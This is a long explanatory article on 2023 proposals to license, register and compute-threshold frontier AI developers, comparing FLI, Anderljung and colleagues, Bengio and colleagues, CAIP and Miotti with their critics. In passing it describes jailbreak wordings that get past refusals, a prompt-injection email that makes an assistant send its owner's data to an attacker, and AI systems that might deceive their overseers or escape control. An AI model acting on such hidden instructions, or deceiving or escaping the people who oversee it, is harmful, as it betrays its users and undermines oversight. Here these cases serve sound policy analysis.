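# Licensing, registration and compute-threshold proposals from AI safety advocates in 2023

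## What did AI safety advocates propose in 2023, and who proposed it?

Between April and October 2023, artificial intelligence (AI) safety organisations and researchers published several licensing, registration and compute-threshold proposals to put developers of the most capable AI systems under government control. They worry that such systems could kill large numbers of people or escape human control. Under the strictest plan, a company would have needed a regulator's approval to train a large model, and no company could have obtained approval above a certain size. Under the mildest, the company would have been asked to report its work and follow safety standards not yet written. Most of these organisations and researchers used, or considered using, the amount of computation that goes into a model to decide which developers the rules should cover.

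OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on the market, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The companies did not stop, but more than 20,000 people had signed the letter by 12 April. That day FLI published *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), which listed measures that governments could take whether or not the companies stopped. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline for a US AI law that included licences, and in November the British government hosted an international AI Safety Summit, which several of the proposers hoped to influence.

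### Compute, frontier models and open weights

A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, when it gets the word wrong. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). 10^26 FLOP is a one followed by 26 zeros. Training compute equals the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the length of the run. Ten thousand chips, each running at 10^15 operations a second for a hundred days, perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in total.

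For scale, OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. OpenAI had not published a figure for GPT-4, but the Future of Life Institute reproduced an estimate by Ben Cottier, of the research group Epoch, that it took about 70 times as much, which would be a little over 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

By 2023 researchers had several years of evidence that larger training runs produce better models. A model's "loss", roughly the size of its errors on the text it is learning to predict, falls along a smooth curve as compute, data and parameters grow. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues reviewed this research in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) and expected scale to account for a good part of AI progress in the following years.

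The curve does not show which abilities will appear, or when. As language models grew, they quite abruptly became able to do modular arithmetic, unscramble words and answer questions in Farsi, while on a few tasks larger models did worse. Rylan Schaeffer and two co-authors argued in 2023 that the abrupt jumps are largely an effect of scoring, because a test that accepts only the exact answer will show a leap where one that gives partial credit would show steady improvement. Anderljung and colleagues answered that the exact result is often what matters, such as whether a driverless car crashes, and that nobody knows in advance which partial-credit scale will predict it.

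The Future of Life Institute went further and wrote that training compute largely tracks the size of a model's risks as well as its capabilities. The loss curves support the claim about capabilities, but there was little direct evidence in 2023 for the claim about risks because, as Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged, no broadly capable model yet seemed to have the dangerous abilities.

Anderljung and colleagues define a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that could have capabilities dangerous to public safety, such as helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks or deceiving the people who are supposed to control it. The definition includes models that only might be dangerous because many of the proposed rules apply before anyone knows what a model can do. They therefore advised regulators to assume that the next generation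 of leading models might qualify. They left out specialised systems, including a drug-discovery program that researchers had deliberately used to find poisons and that produced over 40,000 candidate molecules, because the danger in such cases is intended or at least foreseen and narrower laws can deal with it. They also conceded that their definition was too loose for a statute. Some of them would have preferred to define the frontier by novelty, for instance as any model trained with more compute than those already in use.

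An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The proposers cared about such models because training is expensive and use is cheap. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and running a finished one costs a tiny fraction of that. In February 2023, Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and offered its parameters to researchers who applied. Within a week, people had posted the files on several websites, against Meta's terms, and in March a Stanford team adapted LLaMA into a rough imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. Regulators cannot recall such copies, which is one reason most of the proposals would apply before release. Anderljung and colleagues still regarded open release as an important public good, and suggested holding back only those frontier models that nobody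 yet knew how to deploy safely.

### Licences, registers, certificates and lawsuits

The proposals draw on four legal instruments. A licence is permission that someone must get before acting, just as a driver must pass a test before driving alone. Registration only requires informing an authority, which cannot refuse the registration, as when parents register a birth. A certificate records that someone independent has made a check, such as an inspector's visit to a farm before its produce is sold as organic. Liability means paying for harm after it happens, as when a dog bites a postman and its owner pays for the injury. Liability is strict if the owner must pay even though he took every reasonable care.

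Licensing demands the most of a government, which must find officials who can judge a model before anyone has used it. Liability needs only a court and a defendant who can pay, but it applies only after the harm is done. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to regulate development only for models that could do harm too serious to remedy adequately afterward.

Anderljung and colleagues considered voluntary certification a useful start that would probably prove insufficient. The Future of Life Institute wanted to require accredited outside auditors to certify high-risk systems before release. Such a requirement would work much like licensing, except that a private auditor, not an official, would decide whether a system could be released.

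### The proposers

Most of the argument appeared in five documents, written by rather different people. *Frontier AI Regulation* listed 24 authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that the rules would have covered or that had a stake in them. A note on the first page says that being listed as an author does not mean endorsing every claim.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a new Washington advocacy group, was much smaller. It had four named staff, including a former AI safety researcher as director and a lawyer in charge of legislation. In its launch post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people worried about AI risk, the group contrasted itself with organisations that do research and build credibility for later use. It wanted to get a bill passed while politicians were paying attention, and estimated that about $150,000 in donations would pay for one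 more full-time employee.

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) has 24 authors, largely academics from North America, Europe, Israel and China, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. A 2023 notice from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre of co-author Stuart Russell, dates the paper to 24 October. Another co-author, commenting on a forum copy, recommended it as the work of top academics "with no participation from industry". However, according to the acknowledgements in a revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 20 May 2024), one author advises Google DeepMind, another joined the company after the group had written the manuscript, and three more hold senior positions in or co-founded smaller technology firms.

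Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group Control AI and the AI company Conjecture, took the strictest position. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), which first circulated in October 2023 and was revised in September 2025, addressed the governments about to meet at the British summit.

| Date in 2023 | Document | Proposer | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 April | *Policymaking in the Pause* | Future of Life Institute | Compulsory outside audits and certificates for high-risk systems; a risk assessment before anyone gets access to large amounts of compute; identity checks on big buyers of chips and cloud computing; national AI agencies; strict liability for developers |
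| July | *Frontier AI Regulation* | Anderljung and colleagues | Safety standards; registration and reporting; a supervisory authority with power to punish; possibly licences to deploy, and perhaps to develop, frontier models |
| Summer | Launch post and planned bill | Center for AI Policy | A federal authority to monitor hardware and license frontier development; strict liability for severe harms |
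| 24 October | *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* | Bengio and colleagues | Registration of models, incident reports and monitoring of supercomputers; liability for harms that developers could foresee and prevent; governments ready to license exceptionally capable future models |
| October | *Taking control* | Miotti | A worldwide ban on training above 10^24 FLOP outside one international institution; below that ceiling, proof of safety before any risky training run |

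Beyond the proposals in the table, the Future of Life Institute called for watermarks to trace leaked models, labels for AI-generated content and more public money for safety research. Bengio and colleagues wanted companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

### Precedents

Little of this was new in 2023. On 8 December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT's release, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published the economist Anton Korinek's blueprint for a US agency to regulate advanced AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the agency would monitor progress in AI and oversee systems above a threshold it defined, perhaps based on compute or the number of people affected. It would order impact assessments, act on the risks they uncovered and publish the general lessons. The institute recommended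 that countries base their agencies on this plan and added a duty to keep records of AI safety incidents. Korinek was later one of two corresponding authors on *Frontier AI Regulation*.

Lawyers had looked to a different model, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews the evidence for a new medicine before a company may sell it. Andrew Tutt argued in his law review article "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017) for a federal agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until their makers had shown them to be safe. Anderljung and colleagues cited a January 2022 poll in which 52 per cent of Americans supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does for drugs.

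Some precedents were already law. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips and related equipment to certain destinations. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that the rule gave the US government no information about large domestic training runs, and that Chinese companies had got round it by renting computing power from cloud providers. The institute's model for certification was the European Union's draft AI Act, which already required "conformity assessments" of high-risk systems before use.

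Nearly all the proposers also pointed to industries where licences are routine. Anderljung and colleagues named air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, and Bengio and colleagues named medicines, finance and nuclear energy. Miotti focused on nuclear safety, citing a US standard under which a reactor may raise the cancer risk of people living nearby by no more than 0.1 per cent. The comparison is weakest on this point, because nuclear engineers have methods for estimating such a risk, while Miotti admitted that AI experts do not know how to demonstrate that an advanced model is safe.

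### From standards first to a ban

The proposers disagreed about how much governments should do at once. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation* worked, favoured a gradual approach. GovAI's *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, a submission to the White House science office, asked the government to support safety standards and make developers report training runs above a threshold. It said that frontier models "may" require licences in the future. Anderljung and colleagues likewise thought that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk, and they feared that hasty rules would become hard to change before anyone understood the technology.

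Bengio and colleagues wanted registration immediately and licensing powers in reserve. In the *Science* version, they proposed doing this without first settling how fast AI will improve, by writing strict requirements that take effect automatically when models reach set capability levels and relax if progress slows. The Future of Life Institute and CAIP saw no reason to delay the stronger measures, and Miotti wanted a prohibition.

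Anderljung and colleagues suggested that developers might get a blanket exemption below 10^26 FLOP, perhaps more than anyone had yet used to train a model. Miotti's ceiling was a hundred times lower. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP would have been exempt under the first proposal but illegal for any company to build under the second. By Cottier's estimate, GPT-4 was already well above Miotti's ceiling.

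They also split over voluntary promises. In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic had published a "responsible scaling policy", a commitment to adopt particular safeguards once tests showed that its models had particular dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues asked all the major companies to make similar commitments, with independent scrutiny, until regulation arrived. Miotti thought such commitments close to worthless against the risk of extinction. He argued that they presume a model is safe until a test shows otherwise, that nobody has a complete list of the dangers to test for, and that the companies had reserved the right to break their own rules if a competitor behaved recklessly. The academics later moved some way towards him on the burden of proof. In the *Science* version of their paper, they call on developers to make a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that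 a system will stay within acceptable limits, because tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out.

These differences reflected a disagreement about how soon AI would become dangerous. Miotti cited experts who expected extreme dangers within two to five years, and on that view the dangers could arrive before standards were finished. Anderljung and colleagues thought it very difficult to predict when dangerous capabilities would arrive, and listed the question among their main uncertainties.

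## How would a licence to train or release a model have worked?

*Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, gives the fullest reasoning behind a licence, although it has only a page or two on licences themselves. Most of the paper explains why a government might need to act before a model reaches the public, and what officials would have to know first. The licence comes last, after safety standards and some way for regulators to learn what developers are doing.

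Eight of the 24 authors listed an AI developer as an affiliation: four OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI, Cohere's research arm. A ninth had worked as a contractor for OpenAI. Three of the first six listed authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already recommended licensing to a Senate subcommittee that May, and some readers took the paper for a company proposal. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, an essay by Guha, Lawrence and other Stanford lawyers and computer scientists, credited the paper's licensing scheme to "OpenAI researchers", though that describes only four or five of the 24 authors.

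### Why a government might act before release

Many AI rules that governments had passed or proposed by 2023 applied to particular uses of AI, such as in policing or power grids. Anderljung and colleagues thought such rules would miss much of the danger from frontier models.

"Frontier AI Regulation" described the first as the "unexpected capabilities problem". A developer can test a general-purpose model on only a fraction of the tasks that users will try, and the model's abilities keep growing after release. Users discovered that language models solve more problems when told to reason step by step, and customers can train a model further on their own data or connect it to a calculator or a search engine. Failures can also go unnoticed for years, as when a user found, years after OpenAI released GPT-3, that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. A test at release therefore misses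 some of what the model will be able to do a year later.

The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in use. Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant reading it send its owner's private data to the attacker. Whether a use is harmful often depends on circumstances the developer cannot see, since a model that can write a company newsletter can also write propaganda.

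The proliferation problem is that capabilities spread beyond the developer that first built them. Even without a leak like LLaMA's, competitors commonly reproduce or improve on a new result within one or two years. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in November 2020, and two years later an independent group released an open model of similar ability. Thieves can also steal a model before its developer releases it.

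The case for requiring permission in advance depends on all three problems occurring together. If a company releases a model with a dangerous ability that nobody has noticed, and copies spread, ordering the company to withdraw it achieves little. By July 2023, models had leaked and people had evaded safeguards many times, but dangerous abilities of this kind were still a forecast.

### Standards, information and enforcement

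Anderljung and colleagues proposed a regulatory system with three "building blocks": safety standards, information for regulators, and ways of making developers comply. The standards matter most because inspectors need them to judge whether a developer is complying. They suggested four initial standards. Developers would assess each model, during training and immediately afterwards, for dangerous abilities and for how reliably it does what people intend. Outside experts would also test it, with enough time and access to do so properly. The results would determine how the company could release the model. After release, the company would keep monitoring the model and repeat a lighter assessment, perhaps every three months.

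The rule linking risk to release is the most concrete part of the scheme. It is sketched as four levels, with an imaginary system for each.

| Assessed risk | Imaginary system | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers simple school biology questions | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but considerable uncertainty | An assistant that reads and combines scientific papers as well as a person but has no new ideas | Limits on giving the parameters to high-risk parties, and close monitoring, perhaps for 12 months |
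| Some severe risks, some safe uses | An assistant that helps to create vaccines and could also predict pathogens that escape them | Identity checks on users, prohibited applications, limits on further training |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | An assistant that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No release, protection against theft, possibly deletion |

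They listed voluntary disclosure, compulsory reports, audits and legal protection for whistleblowers as ways for regulators to get information. They added that regulators must protect what they collect, since details of how to build a dangerous model would be a target for theft.

Compliance could start with voluntary certification. A stronger measure would be an authority with power to punish offenders by publishing their names, as financial regulators do, and imposing large fines. In extreme cases it could shut a company out of the market. The paper's example was a developer that repeatedly released models useful to cybercriminals, caused billions of dollars of damage and ignored the regulator's instructions. Officials would need the right to demand documents, visit sites and order audits.

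Such an authority acts after a company has broken a rule, whereas a licensing office would check the company against the standards first.

### Permission to release and permission to train

A release licence would work much like drug approval. The developer would show that it had followed the standards before offering a new frontier model widely, and it would keep the licence only while it continued to follow them.

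Anderljung and colleagues doubted that licensing release alone would be enough. A thief or a careless employee can get a model out before the company has applied to release it. Companies also use models internally and hire crowdworkers to test them, so a model may be in fairly wide use before its official release. A company could also keep a model private and use it to invent things to sell, in which case a rule about release would never apply.

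They therefore suggested a training licence as a possible complement. To get one, a developer might have to show that it could protect the model from theft, kept a register of risks and safety incidents, and had assessed the risks before starting the run. These conditions concern the developer's practices because there is no model to examine before training. They noted that a government could license either the activity or the organisation, but did not choose between the two.

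Governments seldom require approval at the development stage, but the paper cited some precedents. In the United States, anyone flying an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate and must obey operating restrictions, because even a research flight can kill people. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register, follow handling rules, undergo security checks on who has access, and accept inspections.

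The pathogen programme is the closer comparison, since it also deals with theft and with things that are dangerous before anyone sells them. But it works from a list of known agents, whereas an AI regulator would have to license training without knowing whether the model would be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues conceded in an appendix that there was no rigorous way to tell this before training.

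### The conditions the authors set

The authors reserved licences for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other measures look inadequate. They said that before any strict enforcement, governments should first invest in standards and in the tests that make those standards specific. Governments should also have a technical process for keeping the requirements up to date and enough expert staff to avoid depending on the companies for knowledge. Any strict enforcement should burden developers as little as possible, especially small ones, partly because heavy rules could slow safety research.

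These conditions are in tension with the argument for acting early. If dangerous abilities can go unnoticed, the evidence that would justify requiring a licence may appear only after copies of the model are in circulation. The authors acknowledged this difficulty and proposed starting immediately on standards and reporting, which would be useful whether or not licences followed. They gave no test for deciding when to introduce licences.

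Bengio and colleagues dealt with the same difficulty by asking for governments to be given licensing powers in advance. Governments would be able to license the development of models that could, for example, escape human control, and to pause development if worrying abilities appeared. This would have been a training licence, which Anderljung and colleagues had treated as a possible supplement. Bengio and colleagues did not describe how a company would apply for one or how an official would decide whether to grant it.

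### Private auditors and an official licence

Under the certification plan that the Future of Life Institute published in April 2023, a private auditor would test a system for risks such as its usefulness for making weapons, and would issue a certificate only if the developer could show that it had taken appropriate measures. The developer would also have to disclose any remaining risks it considered tolerable and have procedures for limiting the harm. The plan also included systems beyond frontier models if they were likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing, so a bank's credit-scoring program might need a certificate, although the proposal by Anderljung and colleagues would not have covered it.

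The institute did not propose a licence for training at that point. It wanted a risk assessment, including a plan for minimising harm, before anyone got large amounts of computing power, but it did not say who would judge the assessment or whether anyone could reject it.

The design had changed by September. *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the Future of Life Institute submitted to the British prime minister on 10 September, called for licensing large-scale training runs. Applicants would have to show that they had taken the required precautions. Governments would first map large concentrations of AI chips and require developers to report big runs. The proposal kept the independent audits, and a system that failed its audit could not go on the market. A developer would thus have needed approval from an official before training and from a private auditor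 before release, whereas Anderljung and colleagues had started from an official licence at release.

The submission included a draft declaration for governments to sign at the summit. The draft covered the audits and the monitoring of computing power but not licences, which suggests that the institute did not expect the governments to agree on licensing so soon.

### Would licences hold as training got cheaper?

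The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that no design of this kind could last. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they reasoned that people with bad intentions will not apply for a licence, so a government would have to monitor data centres for unlicensed training. It could do this while a dangerous model needs a very large data centre, but better chips and algorithms reduce the cost of reaching any given level of ability. Each year the government would have to watch smaller customers in more countries, until there were too many to follow. In their view, licensing would gain "a few years of time" at most.

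Kapoor and Narayanan noted that the cost of training an image-recognition program to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. If language models followed the same path, a run that costs $50 million would cost $5 million a little over four years later. They also cited Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models. Its developers had used 384 Nvidia chips for 60 days, which Kapoor and Narayanan estimated cost under $1 million.

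That estimate depends on the price of the chips. At the quoted rental prices of between $1.44 and $4.10 per chip per hour, running 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours, would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. Bulk buyers pay less, so the lower figure is reasonable. The larger problem is that Falcon was far behind the frontier. Each of those chips can perform at most about 3 × 10^14 operations a second, so the whole run cannot have exceeded about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the estimate for GPT-4. Falcon showed that it had become cheap to train a model behind the frontier, but the licences would have applied to frontier models, which were still expensive to train.

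The proposers had anticipated this objection. The Future of Life Institute expected the cost of a given model to fall, but expected the most powerful models to remain too expensive for all but the richest developers. Anderljung and colleagues listed the question among their uncertainties. They wrote that if millions of people could one day make a frontier model, governments might have to put more effort into regulating its use and defending against it.

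Both sides can be right about costs, since one describes the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability and the other the cost of staying ahead. They disagree about where the danger lies. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would be as dangerous in the hands of a small laboratory five years later as it was when only one company had it, unless people had used the five years to prepare. Anderljung and colleagues hoped that they would. They wanted companies that make DNA to order to screen requests for dangerous sequences, and expected that safe AI systems could strengthen society's defences. On that view, the few years that Kapoor and Narayanan thought a licence could gain "at most" would be valuable, and gaining them is the licence's purpose.

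Later evidence has strengthened the objection on price. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model had taken about 2.8 million chip-hours and would have cost around $5.6 million at rental prices, not counting earlier research. In the company's own tests, the model performed about as well as leading American systems of that year. The run used far less than the 10^26 FLOP at which Anderljung and colleagues had suggested a rule might start to apply.

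The forecast about the frontier also proved correct. Meta reported in July 2024 that it had trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 chips. That was about forty times as many as Falcon's developers had used a year or so earlier, and each chip was much faster. Meta then let people download the parameters. A licence could have stopped Meta from doing that, but DeepSeek, which also published its parameters, was outside the reach of any American or British licence.

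Anderljung and colleagues had discussed a related worry, that strict rules would drive developers abroad. They suggested applying the rules to any model that people inside a country can use, because companies want to keep their customers and will often follow a large market's rules everywhere. This could work on a company that sells access to a model over the internet, but it would be much less effective for a model released as a free file that anyone can copy.

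### Could officials judge an application?

Guha and colleagues asked whether officials would know how to assess licence applications, even if the government could find every developer and all of them applied. In their essay, they considered whether the technology exists to make disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing work, and whether a government agency could run each of them. They left aside whether Congress would pass such laws.

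Their main technical point about licensing was that approval before sale works best when officials know how people will use the product. A crash test, for example, imitates collisions that happen on real roads, but nobody can design an equivalent for a model that might write both poetry and computer code. There were also no agreed standards for measuring catastrophic risk. Developers change their models often, sometimes to fix a fault, and a regulator would have to decide which changes required a new licence.

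By October 2022 the FDA had already approved more than 500 medical devices that use AI, most of them in the previous five years. It had begun to consider letting manufacturers describe future updates in their first application, so that they would not have to reapply for each one. That might cover changes to a device over time, but not using it on different kinds of patient. Medical devices have one purpose, and Guha and colleagues doubted that the FDA's methods or pace would suit frontier models. The agency's median review of ordinary new drugs still took about ten months in 2018.

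They also doubted that the government could hire the staff it needed, since fewer than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs went to work for it. They thought licensing might target the wrong thing. In an appendix they showed that someone browsing Wikipedia could find much the same pointers to causing a pandemic as students had obtained from chatbots in a widely reported MIT exercise. They argued that it might do more good to tighten control of the laboratories that make pathogens to order, whether or not the customer had used AI.

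Anderljung and colleagues answered some of these objections. They proposed assessing what a model can do and how controllable it is, which does not require knowing every use. They had already said that an ability should count as dangerous only if it significantly raises the risk beyond what people could do without the model, so a chatbot repeating Wikipedia would not count. Their answer on updates was weaker, because they wanted a new assessment before any "large" update but admitted in a footnote that the term needed a definition. They agreed with the critics about standards and staff and had made both a condition of strict enforcement, so the disagreement there is about how long meeting that condition would take.

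The shortage of expertise looks less severe than it did in 2023. Britain and the United States both set up government institutes to test advanced models, and in November 2024 the institutes published a joint evaluation of an Anthropic model, which they had tested before its release. But Anthropic had given them access voluntarily, and they were not deciding whether it could release the model. A licensing office would have to make that decision and defend it in court.

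The problem of standards has proved harder. An official who must grant or refuse a licence needs to rule dangers out, and by May 2024 Bengio and colleagues had concluded that tests cannot reliably do this. In May 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The episode makes the danger more plausible than it seemed to Guha and colleagues, but it also supports their doubts about measurement, because even the developer could not settle the question. Anthropic acted as though the threshold had been crossed. A regulator could adopt the same rule, though it would restrict some harmless models.

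### Registration and audits as alternatives

Guha and colleagues were more favourable to registration. They thought it best suited to a government that lacks information, and useful as a base for other rules, because officials cannot make sense of accident reports unless they know which model each report concerns. There is some evidence that registration improves behaviour, as hedge funds misreported less once they had to register. But registration depends on enforcement. In the United States, researchers must record clinical trial results in a federal database, yet a study of a sample of trials found that almost 55 per cent had broken the reporting rules. Penalties can reach thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided imposing them.

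They also worried that the number of models could overwhelm a registry. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, had more than 120,000, and even a small share of those could be too many. This is a good argument against registering AI models in general, but it is weak against the schemes discussed here because they would have applied to only a handful of developers. The objection becomes serious only if governments keep lowering the threshold as training gets cheaper.

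They concluded that auditing can work if the auditors are independent, and that it is expensive. New York City passed a law requiring companies to have their AI hiring tools audited for bias, then twice delayed enforcing it because so many people asked what the audits should measure. HireVue, which sells hiring software, announced that its product had passed a civil rights audit, but it had apparently restricted what the auditors could examine. It also made readers sign a confidentiality agreement to see the report. Randomised trials of environmental inspections have found that auditors report more truthfully when they are paid from government funds than when the factory pays them.

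This applies directly to the Future of Life Institute's scheme, which depended on private auditors. By September the institute was asking governments to minimise conflicts of interest, but it did not say how. Guha and colleagues suggested a public body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the board that has inspected American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. According to research they cite, that board helps, but it still expected to find deficiencies in 40 per cent of the audits it inspected in 2022. Their other main recommendation was a system for reporting accidents and near misses, which needs few experts and would show the government which risks were real. It would do little to help if the first accident reported was already a catastrophe.

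### Pirate stations

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, had run perhaps the largest licensing programme in the US government. The FCC has issued more than three million licences to use the airwaves. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he described such licences as a blunt instrument. Broadcasters had accepted duties of fairness and diversity in return for their frequencies, but over the years the industry had persuaded the government to weaken or drop those duties. He also thought that licences enrich the companies that hold them.

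His more original argument was that people could easily operate without a licence. The FCC spends a good deal of effort on pirate radio, and one station it shut down during his time consisted of an ordinary laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He expected open-weight models to make "pirate AI" just as easy, with models that were smaller but good enough for fraud and fake video.

Wheeler wanted the new agency and standards that Altman had asked for, but not the licence. The standards would apply to everyone who offers AI and would govern its effects. The FCC regulates household gadgets this way. A Tickle Me Elmo doll gives off a faint radio signal, so the manufacturer had to show that it met the commission's limits, but the FCC did not tell the company how to build the doll.

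Radio is an imperfect comparison because frequencies are scarce, so a broadcasting licence for one company shuts out another, whereas Anderljung and colleagues proposed no limit on the number of developers who could qualify. They also presented frontier regulation as one part of a wider set of policies, and a government could adopt it alongside Wheeler's standards. His approach seems better for fraud, which courts can punish and victims can often recover from. It offers less protection against an engineered pandemic, the sort of harm that those who wanted licences had in mind.

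His pirates are still a problem for licensing. The FCC can find illegal stations by driving round with direction-finding equipment because a radio station has to broadcast, but an unlicensed training run gives off no signal that anyone outside the data centre would notice.

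## How would governments have learned who was training what?

A government can find out whether a company is training a frontier model by asking the company or by asking the businesses that supply its computing power. Advocates proposed both approaches in 2023. Developers' own reports are easy to collect and can describe a model in detail, but only developers who intend to obey the law will submit them. Cloud companies can report customers who would prefer to stay hidden, though they know much less about what those customers are doing.

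### Registers of models

In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly based their plan on the complaint that governments knew only what AI companies had chosen to tell them. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published it on 12 July 2023. Hadfield was a University of Toronto professor who had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018, Cuéllar was Carnegie's president, and O'Reilly ran a technology publisher.

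Their plan would legally require developers to describe every large generative model above a threshold, including its size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. They suggested a threshold near or slightly above GPT-4. Developers would keep the models and data files. In the United States, a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the register. They thought existing laws on export controls and sensitive information might let the register start before Congress acted.

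Customers would do much of the enforcing. The law would forbid using an unregistered model as well as deploying one, so a bank buying access would ask the developer for evidence of registration. This partly answers Guha and colleagues' doubt about whether officials would enforce a register. A developer that filed false information could lose its registration, and then no one could legally deploy or use its model. Officials would therefore have had much the same power over a dishonest developer as an authority that can withdraw a licence, though the plan gave them no grounds for refusing an honest filing.

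The European Union's draft AI Act would have put details of such models in a public database. Hadfield and colleagues instead proposed a register that only governments could see and would have to keep confidential. They attached no safety requirements to it, but saw it as a foundation for licensing if that proved necessary. They also expected it to help investigators, because anyone who evaded such a light duty would deserve closer scrutiny.

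The plan set no date for filing. In 2024 *AI Model Registries*, by McKernon, Glasser, Hadfield and colleagues, put the deadline before public deployment. Under that rule, as under a release licence, a government might learn of a model only after training, or never if the developer kept it private.

Anthropic had already proposed that developers register large training runs with their home government before starting them. It made the suggestion in its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), submitted to an agency of the US Commerce Department in June. It considered 10^26 FLOP a plausible threshold, and President Biden's executive order that October used the same figure for a reporting requirement. The registration could include the model's size and type, total compute, expected completion date, safety plan and risk assessment, procedures for monitoring and halting the run, and the responsible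 staff. Anthropic did not list training data or methods, which Hadfield and colleagues included and which competitors would want to see.

A filing of this kind would give officials time to prepare and a person to call, but no power to stop the run. Anthropic raised the possibility of further measures, including a register of advanced chip transfers, on-site or remote audits, and safety checks before large runs. It said questions remained about how to do this without harming privacy or American competitiveness. OpenAI similarly said that major governments should have insight into training runs above a certain scale, according to *AI labs statements on governance*, a compilation on a public forum.

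### From the factory to the developer

Few companies handle the chips used for frontier training. A company such as Nvidia designs them, and in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips with small enough features. Data-centre operators buy and install the chips. Some operators are cloud companies that rent chips out by the hour, often to AI developers. Each step involves a shipment, an invoice or a bill that somebody could report.

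The Future of Life Institute wanted companies that sell large volumes of high-performance computing components, and cloud companies that rent out large amounts of compute, to check who their customers were. It also wanted governments to monitor the use of compute in data centres, and chips to carry firmware (the built-in software that controls a device) that could alert regulators to large unauthorised training runs. These measures would support the institute's proposed rule that developers complete a risk assessment before they get large amounts of compute. A cloud company would presumably have to refuse to rent that much to a customer who had not completed one. The institute did not say how much compute counted as large.

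In *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information”*, Fist, Depp and Withers (2023) of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, advised the White House science office to set a threshold for frontier models and track the data centres that could reach it within a reasonable time or budget. Operators would have to meet minimum cybersecurity standards and check customers who used large amounts of compute. The three researchers estimated that the checks would affect far less than 1 per cent of cloud users.

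### Checking the customer

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules come from banking, where the law requires banks to identify their clients and report suspicious ones. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for similar rules for AI in May 2023. That October, Janet Egan of the Harvard Kennedy School and Lennart Heim of GovAI developed the idea into a detailed scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023).

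Under one proposal, a new unit in the Commerce Department would set a threshold in total FLOP and review it regularly. The suggested starting point was the amount used to train GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2. Cloud companies already count chip-hours for billing, so they can work out a customer's total without looking at its code or data.

A customer placing an order above the threshold would go through the checks before getting access. If a customer's needs were uncertain, the company would keep a running total of their compute use and issue warnings at, say, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. Anyone who reached it without completing the checks would lose access.

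The company would collect the customer's proof of incorporation and its directors' names. It would also identify the people who ultimately controlled the customer or owned at least a quarter of it, and record their nationality, home address and identity number. It would check these details against government registers, ask in general terms what the compute was for, and watch for usage that did not match the answer.

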